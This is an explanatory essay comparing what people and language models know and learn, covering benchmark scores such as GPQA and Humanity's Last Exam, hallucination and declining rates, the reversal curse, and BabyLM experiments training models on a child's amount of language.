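The bits also stand for different kinds of knowledge. By this measure, the birthdays and employers of 20 million strangers, which nobody could memorise, amount to no more than what one person remembers. Mollica and Piantadosi's 300 bits for the meaning of a single word could store the invented facts about six people. Someone who knows what an accordion is can recognise one by sight or sound and tell when it is out of tune. Experiments with random names and employers do not test how many parameters a model would need for that kind of knowledge.

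For the leading closed models, the largest unknown is the number of parameters. If each parameter stores 2 bits, Li's interval for GPT-5.5's parameter count implies a capacity of 3,000 to 30,000 times Landauer's figure. Sturb and LawrenceC's corrected interval implies about 500 to 17,000 times that figure.

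## Putting the same questions to people and models

People and models can take the same exams, which allows a comparison that counting bits doesn't, since a bit count for faces and melodies isn't comparable to one for birthdays. Exams can measure breadth (how many subjects the test-taker can answer questions in), depth (how specialised the questions can become before the test-taker fails) and reliability (whether the test-taker declines to answer when they don't know). Leading models now match or beat specialists on hard science questions and cover more subjects than any person. Their reliability varies much more, and the tests leave out most of what people know about their own lives.

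### Specialist science questions

Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote the 448 questions in GPQA, a multiple-choice test with four options per question, and tried to make them impossible to answer with a search engine. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that people who had or were working towards a doctorate in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% after allowing for flaws they later identified. Skilled people from outside the field got 34%, although they could search the web and spent more than 30 minutes per question on average.

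Random guessing would score 25%. If people either know an answer or guess, the share they know is:

known = (score − 0.25) / 0.75

By this formula, the specialists knew 53% of the answers and the outsiders 12%.

Developers usually report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. GPT-4 got 39% of them right when the test came out. In November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 96.5% in tests by OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models. It scored 96.4% in an October run by the research organisation Epoch AI, according to LLM Reference. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, another independent test, gives 96.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. All three scores amount to about seven wrong answers, so the differences between them are too small to be meaningful.

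Artificial Analysis compares these results with the human scores of 65% and 34%, but those scores come from the full set of 448 questions. A question entered the Diamond subset only if both specialists who checked it got it right and most of the outsiders got it wrong. The original specialists therefore scored 100% on the subset. New specialists would probably score between 65% and 100%, so the models' lead is smaller than the apparent 31 points.

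The specialists' score also combines the results of many people, each answering questions in one field. Someone who scored 65% in their own science and 34% in each of the other two would average about 44% on a test divided equally among the three. A model gets 96% on all three sciences together.

### An exam in a hundred subjects

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) introduced a much broader test, with 2,500 questions on subjects from mathematics to the humanities. Epoch AI counts more than 100 subjects and nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. They contributed two or three questions each on average. If every subject had the same number of questions, a professor who could answer only the questions in ten subjects, but all of those, would score about 10%.

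For this reason, the exam has no human baseline like GPQA's. The closest equivalent is the contributors as a group, who together know all the answers except any they got wrong. A table from September 2026 lists Claude Opus 5.5 as answering 61.4% of the text-only questions correctly. That is far more than one person could plausibly answer, but for most of the questions the model missed, at least one specialist knew the answer.

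*Humanity's Last Exam* makes models look worse because of how the organisers chose its questions. They accepted only questions that the leading models of the time got wrong and that then passed two rounds of expert review. The low early scores were therefore partly due to this selection, and the exam leaves out everything those models already knew. GPQA Diamond has the opposite bias, since its questions had to be ones that people from outside the field got wrong. Neither score measures what share of a subject a person or model knows. To measure that, the examiner would have to draw questions at random from a defined body of knowledge, as vocabulary researchers draw words from a dictionary.

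Some of the questions also have faults. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked and revised the exam in *HLE-Verified* after other researchers complained of errors that could distort comparisons between models. Artificial Analysis now uses a refined set of 1,000 questions, with 500 on knowledge and 500 on reasoning (*Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*). This division helps because someone can know every relevant theorem and still fail to solve a mathematics problem. A total score on GPQA or the original exam mixes the two abilities.

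### Guessing and declining to answer

Short factual questions come closer to testing knowledge alone. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of questions that each have one indisputable answer. They chose questions that were difficult for GPT-4 and marked each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. An ideal model would answer as many as it could and decline those it was unsure of. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) replaced the set with 1,000 cleaner questions, because the original had some wrong answers in its key and included too many questions on certain topics.

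Models differ widely in how often they decline to answer. When Epoch AI put the 1,000 questions to models without further instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined only 2%. A simple count of correct answers would have understated how many questions the two Claude models could answer correctly. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* explains that in August 2026 the organisation began adding a note that this was a guessing game with no penalty for being wrong. The models it retested had declined an average of 15% of questions without the note, and declined less than 1% with it.

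That instruction makes the test better at measuring knowledge, but it removes any evidence of reliability. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* takes the opposite approach and subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. A declined question counts as zero. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, answering changes its expected score by:

*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

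It therefore gains by answering only when it is more likely to be right than wrong.

The questions cover business, law, health, software, the sciences and the humanities. When the test came out in November 2025, only three models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. Most models gave more wrong answers than right ones. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* dropped the questions that had become too easy, and Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest score on the new version, 54.

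Artificial Analysis also reports a hallucination rate, the percentage of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. For two of the leading models, the published figures are enough to estimate the shares of right and wrong answers. Gemini 4 Carbon has a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, and only one combination of right and wrong answers fits both.

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
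|---|---|---|
| Right | 68% | 59% |
| Wrong | 22% | 5% |
| Declined or partly right | 10% | 37% |
| Net score | 46 | 54 |
| Hallucination rate | 69% | 11% |

Claude Fable 5.1 got more questions right than any other model, and its 68% is the better measure of how much a model can produce. When it could not answer correctly, though, it usually gave a wrong answer instead of leaving the question unanswered, so someone who cannot check the answers would be better off with Gemini 4 Carbon.

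A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate in September 2026, at 1%. A model that small knows few of the answers, so it can reach that rate only by declining to answer almost every question.

None of these short-fact tests includes scores for people working from memory. The vocabulary test described earlier penalised people for bluffing, but it covered only words. It is therefore hard to say whether the best models are more or less reliable than an educated adult facing the same questions and penalty.

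### Asking a model for everything it knows

Researchers can also have a model write out its knowledge, so that they don't have to choose the questions. Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) did this with GPT-5.1 in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*. They began by asking for facts about Vannevar Bush, an American engineer, as short statements with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Europe, has major city, Munich". Their program then asked for facts about each new person, place or thing that the answers mentioned, and repeated the process.

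The program had to work out which names referred to the same thing. "Munich" can mean a city or a film, while "The Big Apple" and "New York City" mean the same place. For each new name, a second model looked at the statement it came from and at short descriptions of similar entries, then matched it to one of them or created a new entry. This step reduced the number of eurozone members listed in the collection from 365 to 30, still more than the actual 21.

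The result, GPTKB 2.0, took 70 days to build. The table compares it with an earlier version, which *GPTKB v1.5* (2025) describes.

| | GPTKB v1.5 | GPTKB 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1 |
| Statements | 100 million | 38.4 million |
| People, places and things | 6.1 million | 1.6 million |
| True, according to human checkers | 75% of 100 | 94.5% of 200 |
| Cost of running the models | $14,136 | $6,992 |

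Much of the rise in accuracy may come from clearer statements. The checkers of GPTKB 2.0 saw a description of each subject, so they knew, for example, which Munich a statement was about. *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) reports that an automated judge rated 92.8% of a larger sample true with the descriptions and 80% without them. The 80% figure may therefore be the fairer one to compare with the older version's 75%.

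A person stating one fact every ten seconds would need every waking hour for 18 years to state 38.4 million facts. Nobody has extracted a person's knowledge in this way, so there is no human total to compare with this figure.

The collection almost certainly contains only a small part of what GPT-5.1 has stored. Even if each statement held 50 bits, about as much as all the facts in one of the invented biographies, the collection would hold less than 2 billion bits. The lower end of Li's estimate for GPT-5.1 is 198 billion parameters, which could store about 200 times as much at 2 bits each. Some of that space must hold grammar and other skills, but Hu and colleagues also think that many rare facts are missing from the collection.

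GPTKB 2.0 covers much more than the best-known facts. In a sample of 1,000 entries, 36.8% were not in Wikidata, and Hu and colleagues confirmed on the web that about nine in ten such entries were real. Coverage is uneven, with about 86,000 entries for the United States and 1,000 for China in one count.

### Reversed questions and rare facts

A model can answer a question about a fact correctly but fail when the question is reversed. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" did not learn that B is A. A model that learns from its training text that Alice's husband is Bob may be unable to name Bob's wife. People have a milder version of this difficulty, for example when reciting the alphabet backwards.

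More training text does not automatically solve the reversal curse. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues explain that a few facts appear very often while most are rare, so even trillions of tokens may contain many facts in only one order.

The reversal curse is weaker in current models. Calderon and colleagues considered only facts that each model had stored, and found that GPT-5 could answer 82.9% of direct questions and 74% of reversed ones without reasoning first. Reasoning reduced the gap from nine percentage points to two, so the problem in leading models is now mainly recalling facts they have stored.

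Researchers have also tried to prevent the reversal curse during training. Golovneva and colleagues trained models on each text twice, once in the normal order and once in reverse, keeping names intact. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, changed the training data for a one-billion-parameter model and raised its success on reversed questions from almost zero to 50%. But *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) suggests that such fixes may make a model store the two directions of a fact as separate entries. This would fit the earlier finding that learning a fact in both directions takes as much capacity as learning two facts.

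Models also do worse on rare facts than their average scores suggest. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Without reasoning, however, it could recall only 63.3% of the rare facts it had stored, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones.

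Facts outside Wikipedia can be much harder for models. On the sixth of Li's seven levels of obscurity, GPT-5.5 answered 67.4% of the questions correctly and GPT-5 answered 43.9%. On the seventh, the best models got between 22% and 28%, and some of those answers were probably lucky guesses. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably name the field and one genuine work of a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations, which any of that person's colleagues could do.

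When a model lacks a rare fact, it may invent one. Li and his peers have long asked new models about Hackergame, an annual computer security contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024, GPT-4o identified the contest but made up the names of its challenges. Nine months later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed 19 real challenges. Invented facts can also appear among true ones. *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (2024) describes the first version of GPTKB, which got most facts about the cartoonist Jorge Cham right but listed a made-up spouse.

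### Questions seen in training

A model may also have been trained on the test questions, because questions and answers that researchers publish can end up in later training data. A model that has memorised an answer may know nothing else about the subject. Epoch AI suspects that Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Instruct was trained on questions from SimpleQA Verified.

Examiners can detect memorisation by keeping some questions secret. Scale Labs, which helped create Humanity's Last Exam, holds back a private set for this purpose. Artificial Analysis compared public and private questions across 86 models and found that average scores were only 0.2 points lower on the public questions. This is good evidence that memorised questions do not explain the results on AA-Omniscience, but it does not rule out memorisation on GPQA, whose questions have been public for years.

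Errors in the answer key also limit these tests. When Li prepared obscure questions from Wikidata, between a third and nearly half of the candidate questions of some types failed an independent check on the web. Examiners have more trouble finding the right answers to more obscure questions, so they can mark a model's correct answer wrong.

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Despite these faults, the tests show that models have broader published knowledge than any person. Nobody could score 96% across three sciences and also answer most of the specialist questions from a hundred subjects, let alone two-thirds of the questions on a test spanning law, medicine and software. A model can have this breadth without knowing more than the best specialist in each field.

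All of these exams use questions whose answers an examiner can look up or confirm with a specialist. Much of what people know can't be checked this way, such as which stair creaks, how to get home from the station in the dark, who fell out with whom at a cousin's wedding, and how a friend sounds when something is wrong. If examiners drew questions at random from one person's memory, that person would do very well, while a model or a stranger would get most of them wrong. Such an exam would show that the model knows little about that person's life, but not that people in general know more than the model.

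This private knowledge may be most of what a person retains. By the earlier estimates, a native language is a tiny share of the total and school takes up little of a person's waking time. Much of the rest must concern particular people, places and events, which no public examination covers.

Written questions are a poor test of bodily skill. A model would outscore many good cyclists on a written exam about riding a bicycle, because it can explain how to ride and they cannot. The philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term "tacit knowledge" for what people know but cannot fully put into words. To compare such skills, an examiner would have to put the model in control of a body and test its riding against a person's.

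Workplaces depend both on knowledge that is hard to put into words and on knowledge that people could write down but usually don't. An experienced nurse may know from a patient's colour that something is wrong, but find it hard to explain how. The nurse may also know which doctor to ring at three in the morning, which would be easy to write down, but staff usually learn it from each other. A model could use this second kind of knowledge if someone typed it in or gave it access to the hospital's messages, so its absence from the training corpus is a gap in the model's information, not evidence that it cannot learn.

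## What models learn from a child's amount of language

Developers train leading models on tens of thousands of times as many words as a person meets by adulthood. To remove that difference, researchers can train a model on 10 to 100 million words and then test what it has learned. If the model handles language as well as a child does, developers need the trillions of extra tokens only for breadth of knowledge. If it doesn't, children either learn more from each word or also learn from something other than words.

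### The BabyLM Challenge

Most of these experiments are connected with the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023. Entrants train a model from scratch on at most 10 million words (the Strict-Small track) or 100 million (the Strict track). At the rates given earlier, adults speak 10 million words near an average child in just over two years, and a person has encountered 100 million by about age nine. The organisers supply a mixture of conversations, stories, film subtitles and simple encyclopedia articles, but entrants may use other text of the same length.

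These limits apply only to the amount of text. In the first two rounds entrants could repeat the text as often as they liked, but since 2025 they have had to stop after ten passes. Ten passes through 100 million words make a billion, more than anybody could hear by the age of 18. The organisers defended repetition by arguing that people can keep learning from what they remember hearing. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, object that the organisers gave no justification for this.

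Entrants may also use as much computing power as they like, as *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reported a strong correlation between the computing power used for an entry and its score. That link held less fully a year later, according to *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, 2025).

The 2026 round has a new multilingual track, with tests in English, Dutch and Chinese. The separate tracks for learning from images and from interaction are now part of the two main ones, according to the contest's website (BabyLM, 2026). The workshop is planned for late October in Budapest (*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, 2026). The tests cover grammar, basic knowledge of the world and keeping track of objects in a story (*Subword Segmental BabyLMs*, 2026). The organisers also compare each model's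 predictions with people's reading times and with the ages at which children learn words.

### Grammar tests with pairs of sentences

The main grammar test is BLiMP, a collection of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. The two sentences in a pair differ in one point of grammar, for example:

- Mary likes her bike.
- Mary like her bike.

The tester calculates the probability the model gives to each sentence and counts the pair as correct if the grammatical one is more probable. The model doesn't have to judge or explain anything. Suppose a model gives "likes" a probability of 1 in 512 after "Mary", and "like" 1 in 8,192. These probabilities correspond to nine and 13 bits, so if the other words contribute the same number of bits to both sentences, the grammatical sentence's total is four bits lower, which makes it 16 times as probable. Guessing would get half the pairs right.

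Testers compare pairs of sentences because a sentence's probability depends mostly on its meaning. A sentence about a bike is more probable than one about a harpsichord, whatever their grammar. Comparing two sentences about the same bike removes that effect.

To set the human standard, 20 paid participants each judged 335 pairs. Individually, they agreed with the answer key close to 90% of the time, and their combined verdict matched it for 96% of the pairs. Some linguists think the comparison overstates the models' ability, because people can tell that a sentence is ungrammatical without seeing a correct version beside it.

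### Scores from 10 and 100 million words

Bazin and colleagues gathered results from the first three rounds of BabyLM and from related experiments. These are some of the BLiMP scores:

| Model | What it learns to predict | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-BERT (2024 winner) | Next words and hidden words | 81% | 86% |
| ELC-BERT (2023 winner) | Hidden words | 80% | 85% |
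| MiniBERTa | Hidden words | 73% | 80% |
| GPT-2 | Next words | 66% | 75% |

GPT-BERT comes closest to people, but no model in the review performs consistently at human level on any grammar test. GPT-BERT's score when trained on 10 million words is somewhat uncertain, because Bazin and colleagues give 81% in their text and 71% in an appendix. The higher figure fits their description of GPT-BERT as the best model, since with the lower one ELC-BERT would be nine points ahead of it on the same amount of training text.

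Most of the gap between the rows comes from the design of the models. GPT-2 learns to predict the next word from the words before it. The BERT models learn to fill in hidden words from the words on both sides. ELC-BERT, in which each layer can draw on all the earlier ones, did better with 10 million words than GPT-2 did with 100 million. GPT-BERT is one network trained on both tasks. The winner of the 2025 Strict-Small track built on GPT-BERT by hiding words less often once the model could predict them easily. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) reports that fill-in-the-blank models also won all three tracks of a Chinese contest with 18 teams.

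However, a child listening to a sentence doesn't know how it will end, and also learns to speak, which a pure fill-in-the-blank model cannot do, so GPT-2's lower scores may be the fairer comparison. GPT-BERT's training text also wasn't much like what a child hears. A third of it came from BabyLM's collection, a third from educational web pages and a third from Cosmopedia, which a larger language model wrote. Only about 10% of the training text was conversation with children.

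Grammar scores don't seem to have risen since 2024. Charpentier reports that some 2025 entries beat the best methods of earlier years overall, but the Strict winner scored only 77% on BLiMP. In May 2026, the best score for English in the new multilingual track was 80.75%, according to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026). Researchers don't all run the test the same way, so differences of a few points between years may mean little.

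If each tenfold increase in text kept adding five percentage points, GPT-BERT would reach 90% with about 630 million words and 96% with 10 billion. Bazin and colleagues cite evidence that children process grammar much as adults do by age five, after hearing about 50 million words. By this estimate, the model needs between 13 and 200 times as much text as a child. That gap is far smaller than the one between Llama 3.1's training corpus and an ordinary adult's exposure, which is 65,000 to one. The estimate extrapolates a long way from two data points and covers only common constructions.

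Models trained on small datasets may also perform worse because they have enough capacity to memorise the text instead of learning general patterns. Ten million words contain about 55 million bits, while a model with 124 million parameters, the size of the GPT-2 in these comparisons, could store about 450 million bits at the rate Morris and colleagues measured.

### Questions and other rare constructions

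BLiMP mostly tests grammar that appears in any large sample of English. Linguists have argued for decades about rarer constructions, such as questions formed from a statement with two clauses. English speakers turn "Mary who doesn't like her car does like her bike" into a question by moving the "does" of the main clause to the front, giving "Does Mary who doesn't like her car like her bike?" Moving the first auxiliary verb instead would give "Doesn't Mary who like her car does like her bike?"

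Either rule works for simple sentences. Noam Chomsky argued that children hear too little to choose between such rules by statistics alone, so they must be born with constraints specific to language. This is the "poverty of the stimulus" argument. A model that learned the right rule from a child's input without such constraints would be evidence against it.

So far, small models have mostly failed. In 2023, Aditya Yedetore and colleagues trained two kinds of network on 9.6 million words of conversations with children from CHILDES. The networks followed the correct rule in 26% and 15% of the test questions, and usually moved the first auxiliary instead. PoSH-Bench, a set of 4,500 sentence pairs from 2026, covers questions and three other disputed areas of grammar. GPT-2 scored 65% on it after training on 10 million words of partly child-directed text and 69% after 50 million. Its results on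 questions, the construction at the centre of the argument, stayed close to chance with both amounts of text.

Futrell and Mahowald (2026) reply in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* that such failures may come from the training task. They point to an experiment in which researchers changed what networks had to predict, and the networks then learned the correct rule from the same data on which earlier networks had learned the wrong one. This result weakens the case for inborn rules of grammar, but Bazin and colleagues note that the experiment didn't use child-directed text.

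In *Bigger is not always better*, Wilcox (2025) interprets the first BabyLM results more favourably, as showing that models can learn robust generalisations about language from a human amount of text. This is compatible with the low scores on questions, because a model can master many constructions and still miss a few that every child gets right. It's too early to say that these models refute Chomsky's argument, but their failures don't prove it either, since a better-designed model might succeed when trained on the same text.

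### Child-directed speech, ordering and feedback

Training models on text more like what children hear improves scores on some tests but not others. GPT-2 trained on 4.3 million words scored 61% on BLiMP whether the words came from CHILDES or from Wikipedia. The source made no difference either on Zorro, a similar test that uses only words common in speech to children. But on PoSH-Bench, training on 10 million words of the partly child-directed collection gave a score of 65%, compared with 49% for the same amount of Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues found no consistent pattern across studies, and suspect that children respond to something in speech that these models can't pick up, such as who is talking.

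Children also encounter simple sentences before complicated ones, and many BabyLM entrants have imitated this with a curriculum, which is training text arranged from easy to hard. They have ranked the text by sentence length, range of vocabulary and grammatical complexity. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports one significant improvement from the first round, but later attempts have not produced consistent gains. Ordering the text by how the model responds to each piece works better, but parents could not do this for a child. According to research that Frank cites, parents also don't finely adjust their speech to a child's level.

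Feedback from a teacher model had a more striking effect. Mayer Martins and colleagues first trained a small model on BabyLM text, then had it write 331,200 short stories. The teacher, a model with eight billion parameters, gave each story up to three points each for readability, coherence and creativity, and the researchers trained the small model to raise its score. With this feedback, a model that had processed 90 million words scored higher than one that had processed 500 million without it. By their count, one million words of interaction helped as much as 410 million words of ordinary training.

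Part of that efficiency comes from how input is counted. The teacher, a version of Llama 3.1, was trained on trillions of tokens, and that training influenced the student through the teacher's scores. The student also learned from stories it wrote itself, which don't count as input. These could be up to 100 tokens each and total up to 33 million tokens. The student improved mostly at storytelling, as scored by the same teacher. For the model that had processed 900 million words, most scores on the BabyLM tests hardly changed, although its accuracy at tracking objects through a story rose from 30.3% to 33.1%.

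### Transcripts from individual families

BabyLM's collections pool text from many sources, so they can't show what a model would learn from one child's surroundings. In *Baby Scale*, Feng and colleagues trained a separate model for each of 20 English-speaking families, using transcripts from head cameras the children wore between the ages of six months and three years. They also trained a model on the families' combined transcripts. They repeated each experiment five times with two sizes of GPT-2 and two of GPT-BERT, and dropped any test item with a token that never occurred in the transcripts.

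Models trained on one family's transcripts averaged between 55 and 58% on Zorro, where guessing would get 50%. Training on all the families' transcripts raised the average to between 63 and 67%. Combining families without increasing the amount of text didn't reliably help. Scores also differed by several points between models trained on similar amounts of text from different families. The better models tended to come from transcripts with more varied grammatical patterns and more talk from the child as well as the caregiver.

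The transcripts contain only a small part of what the children heard. The average family supplied 142,000 tokens, which is less than two weeks of speech at LENA's rate of 12,700 words a day, and the largest supplied about two months' worth. All 20 families together supplied 2.8 million tokens, or about seven months' worth. These experiments show how quickly a model starts to pick up grammar, but not what it could learn from everything one child hears.

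Feng and colleagues also checked whether the words a model predicted well were those that children learn early. They found some relationship, but the models' predictions were no better than simple word counts for estimating when children learn each word.

### Word learning that speeds up

Frank compared how vocabulary grows in children and in models. For children, he used checklists that parents filled in more than once, ticking the words their child said. The checklists covered 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months in five datasets, three from the United States and one each from Norway and Japan.

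He started from a simple picture of word learning. Each word is a bucket, and each time the child hears the word, a drop falls into it. The child says the word once the bucket is full. Frank's formula turns this into a probability, expressed as log-odds (the logarithm of the chance that the child says the word divided by the chance that the child doesn't):

log-odds = ξ + κ log(t / 18) + log H − δ

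Here *t* is the child's age in months, ξ is how efficiently that child learns, δ is how difficult the word is, and *H* is a constant for the number of waking hours in a month. The exponent κ (kappa) determines how the odds grow with age. If κ is 1, the odds rise in proportion to age, and so to the amount of speech the child has heard, because adults talk at a roughly constant rate over these years. If κ is higher, each hour of speech raises the odds by more as the child gets older.

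Frank's estimates of κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. The table applies the estimate from the largest American dataset, 11.5, to a word that a child has a 10% chance of saying at 18 months.

| Age | Chance if κ = 1 | Chance if κ = 11.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 10% | 10% |
| 21 months | 11% | 40% |
| 24 months | 13% | 75% |
| 30 months | 16% | 98% |

With κ fixed at 1, the formula fits real children badly. It can account for how much later they learn some words than others only if the ages of learning range from 5 months to 21 years. The estimates stayed high when Frank removed the easiest or hardest words from the checklists, changed the rules for excluding doubtful records, or added children with only two checklists.

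For comparison, he trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on up to 24 million words from CHILDES, roughly a three-year-old's total. He measured how well they predicted each word on the checklists, both during training and across 180 models trained on different amounts of text. The exponent for a typical word was about 1. The models' average error followed a scaling law, a fitted formula that here predicts error from the amount of training data *D*:

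error = E + B / D<sup>0.32</sup>

*E* is the error that no amount of text could remove, because language is never fully predictable. Every doubling of the text removed about 20% of the model's remaining avoidable error. The same kind of calculation for children showed a return that grew with each doubling.

The comparison between 11 and 1 is somewhat indirect, because a child either says a word or doesn't, whereas a model's probability for a word can improve by tiny steps. A model's learning would also look sudden if one recorded only whether that probability had passed some threshold. Frank did fit the same type of curve to both, and children's exponents remained far higher, but saying a word is still a different achievement from predicting it.

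The formula also can't separate faster learning from more consistent behaviour. Its age term can be regrouped:

κ log t + ξ − δ = κ [log t − (δ − ξ) / κ]

The right-hand side also describes a child whose drops never change size but whose use of a word depends much less on chance than the formula assumes when κ is 1. So the steep curves alone don't prove acceleration. Frank provides further evidence by estimating how many times children have heard each word when they begin to say it. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may repeat "ibex" after a single visit to the zoo. Within each class of words, children needed fewer exposures to the words they began to say later. This supports his conclusion, but checklists contain words that toddlers commonly say, so a rare word may appear on them only if children learn it easily.

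Frank acknowledges that parents' reports also reflect a child's growing ability to talk, and that he observed children without changing how they learned. As children get older, their brains get faster, they know more words and they have heard more speech, and his data can't separate the effects of these changes. The models were also small by current standards. Larger ones can learn a new word from a single prompt, through in-context learning, but they usually need to train on far more language than a child hears before they can do this. His results describe how conventional models learn from a child's amount of text. It is still unknown whether another training method could produce acceleration.

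### Learning from a child's head camera

Transcripts leave out what the child was looking at. In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues published an experiment in *Science* that added some of this visual information. They used 61 hours of video from one child's head-mounted camera. The video came from SAYCam, a collection of about 400 hours from three children. Their model converted each video frame and each utterance into a list of numbers. Training made the lists for a frame and the words spoken at that moment more alike than the lists for mismatched pairs. To test the model, the researchers gave it a word and four pictures and checked whether it picked the picture that matched the word.

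The model learned to connect some words with objects, but *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) notes that questions remain about how robust and general such learning is. Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, used automatic transcription to get seven times as much training data so they could repeat the experiment with each of the three children.

The 2024 model went through its shuffled video hundreds of times, while a child lives through each day once. Norman, Lake and Ren (2026), in *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input*, trained a model on the recordings in a single pass from beginning to end. The model also trained on a store of earlier moments, a rough equivalent of memory. It outperformed other methods for learning from a continuous stream and came much closer than they did to the performance of a model trained in the usual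 way.

Parents often talk about things that are out of view, or name an object a few seconds before or after the child looks at it. *Objects Before Words* (Silva, Gebreselasie and colleagues, 2026) describes a model designed to pick out separate objects in the video before connecting them with words. It scored 2.6 percentage points higher than the 2024 model. *BabyVLM-V2* (2025) instead discarded clips in which the words didn't match the picture. It used an existing program to judge the match, so a system with much more training selected what the model would learn from.

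Adding vision has not yet made models better at language itself. In BabyLM's 2024 round, no entry in the track for images and text beat the organisers' baseline models. In 2025, one team in the *Proceedings of the First BabyLM Workshop* did better than earlier baselines, but its models with vision still did worse than text-only models on tests of language alone. Images can teach a model what "ball" refers to, which no transcript can, but they don't obviously help it learn where to put the auxiliary verb in a question.

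### World knowledge and reasoning

Small models come closest to people in common grammar. With a child's amount of text, they also learn to predict a few hundred everyday words, though more slowly than children appear to. They do far worse on tests of knowledge about the world. In the experiments on individual families, scores on EWoK, which tests whether a model can tell plausible events from implausible ones, stayed at chance (50%) even with all 20 families' transcripts. Models scored at most 51% on a test of whether they can infer that a new kind of thing shares the properties of its category.

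The same types of model improved on all four of the study's tests when Feng and colleagues trained them on 10 million to 200 million words of invented conversations between adults and children. GPT-4 wrote these conversations to cover many situations, so they probably contain more explicit information about the world than real family talk does. A toddler knows that a dropped cup falls from seeing it happen, without being told. Because a child has this experience as well as words, a model's failure on such questions after training on identical transcripts doesn't show that it learns less from what it receives.

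The results provide even less evidence about reasoning. BabyLM includes questions about short passages and about whether one sentence follows from another, but entrants first train their models further on examples of each task. The scores therefore reflect both what a model learned from its 10 or 100 million words and what it learned from the examples. A five-year-old who has never seen such a test can follow the instructions after hearing them once, but no one has shown that a model trained only on a child's amount of text can do the same.

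## Why people need less data

The data gap between people and models depends on what they are learning. Llama 3.1 processed about 65,000 times as many words as an ordinary person encounters by age 18, but much of that text covered subjects the person never studied. For common English grammar, the gap estimated from the BabyLM results was only 13 to 200 times. An explanation that accounts for a tenfold difference would therefore explain much of the gap in grammar but very little of the gap in total exposure.

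### What evolution could supply

Many people argue that evolution did the training in advance. A person is born with a brain shaped by hundreds of millions of years of selection, while a model starts from random numbers.

The genome limits how much information evolution can pass on. Its 3 billion letters, at two bits each, hold at most 6 billion bits, while the brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses. That is about one bit for every 17,000 synapses, so genes cannot set the strength of each connection. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Patel have made similar arguments, and Patel adds that only 1 to 2% of the genome codes for proteins.

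This rules out inherited connection strengths but not inherited knowledge. The genome's six billion bits are six times Landauer's estimate of everything a person remembers. Even 1% of the genome, 60 million bits, is nearly five times the 12.5 million bits that Mollica and Piantadosi allowed for knowing English. People don't inherit vocabulary, but the genome could easily hold a few million bits of useful assumptions about objects, faces or danger.

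Patel suggests that evolution also shaped how the brain learns, by finding good hyperparameters (settings such as how fast to adjust connections) and good loss functions (the formulas that define an error). Adam Marblestone, a researcher he interviewed, thinks the loss functions mattered more. In an animal, these would include hunger, pain, social signals and curiosity.

The best evidence for built-in rewards comes from video games. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player must do many things right before scoring any points, so a program that learns only from points rarely has anything to learn from. The LessWrong post on sample efficiency describes two programs, Never Give Up and Agent57, that were also rewarded for reaching unfamiliar situations. Agent57 beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in an Atari collection. This shows that a simple inborn drive can make an otherwise hopeless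 task learnable, but it doesn't show that the program can then learn with as little practice as a person. According to the post, Steven Byrnes doubts that rewards explain much of the gap.

People may also need less data because the brain has a better learning rule. Nobody knows what rule the brain uses, but it is probably not backpropagation, the method that works out how to adjust each parameter of a model. Researchers have designed alternatives that neurons could plausibly carry out, but so far these don't match backpropagation on the tasks that matter to developers. There is therefore little sign that the brain's rule alone would save much data.

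One experiment tests whether a compact starting point helps a model learn language. Lee and colleagues first trained a model on about 160 million tokens from cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to short rules, and then on ordinary text. According to the LessWrong post, the model reached a given level of performance 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as one that started from scratch. It also did better than a model first trained on ten times as much web text. Most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers reset the attention layers, the parts of the network that relate each token to earlier ones. The model had apparently learned to look for a hidden rule, the kind of skill that a genome might be able to encode.

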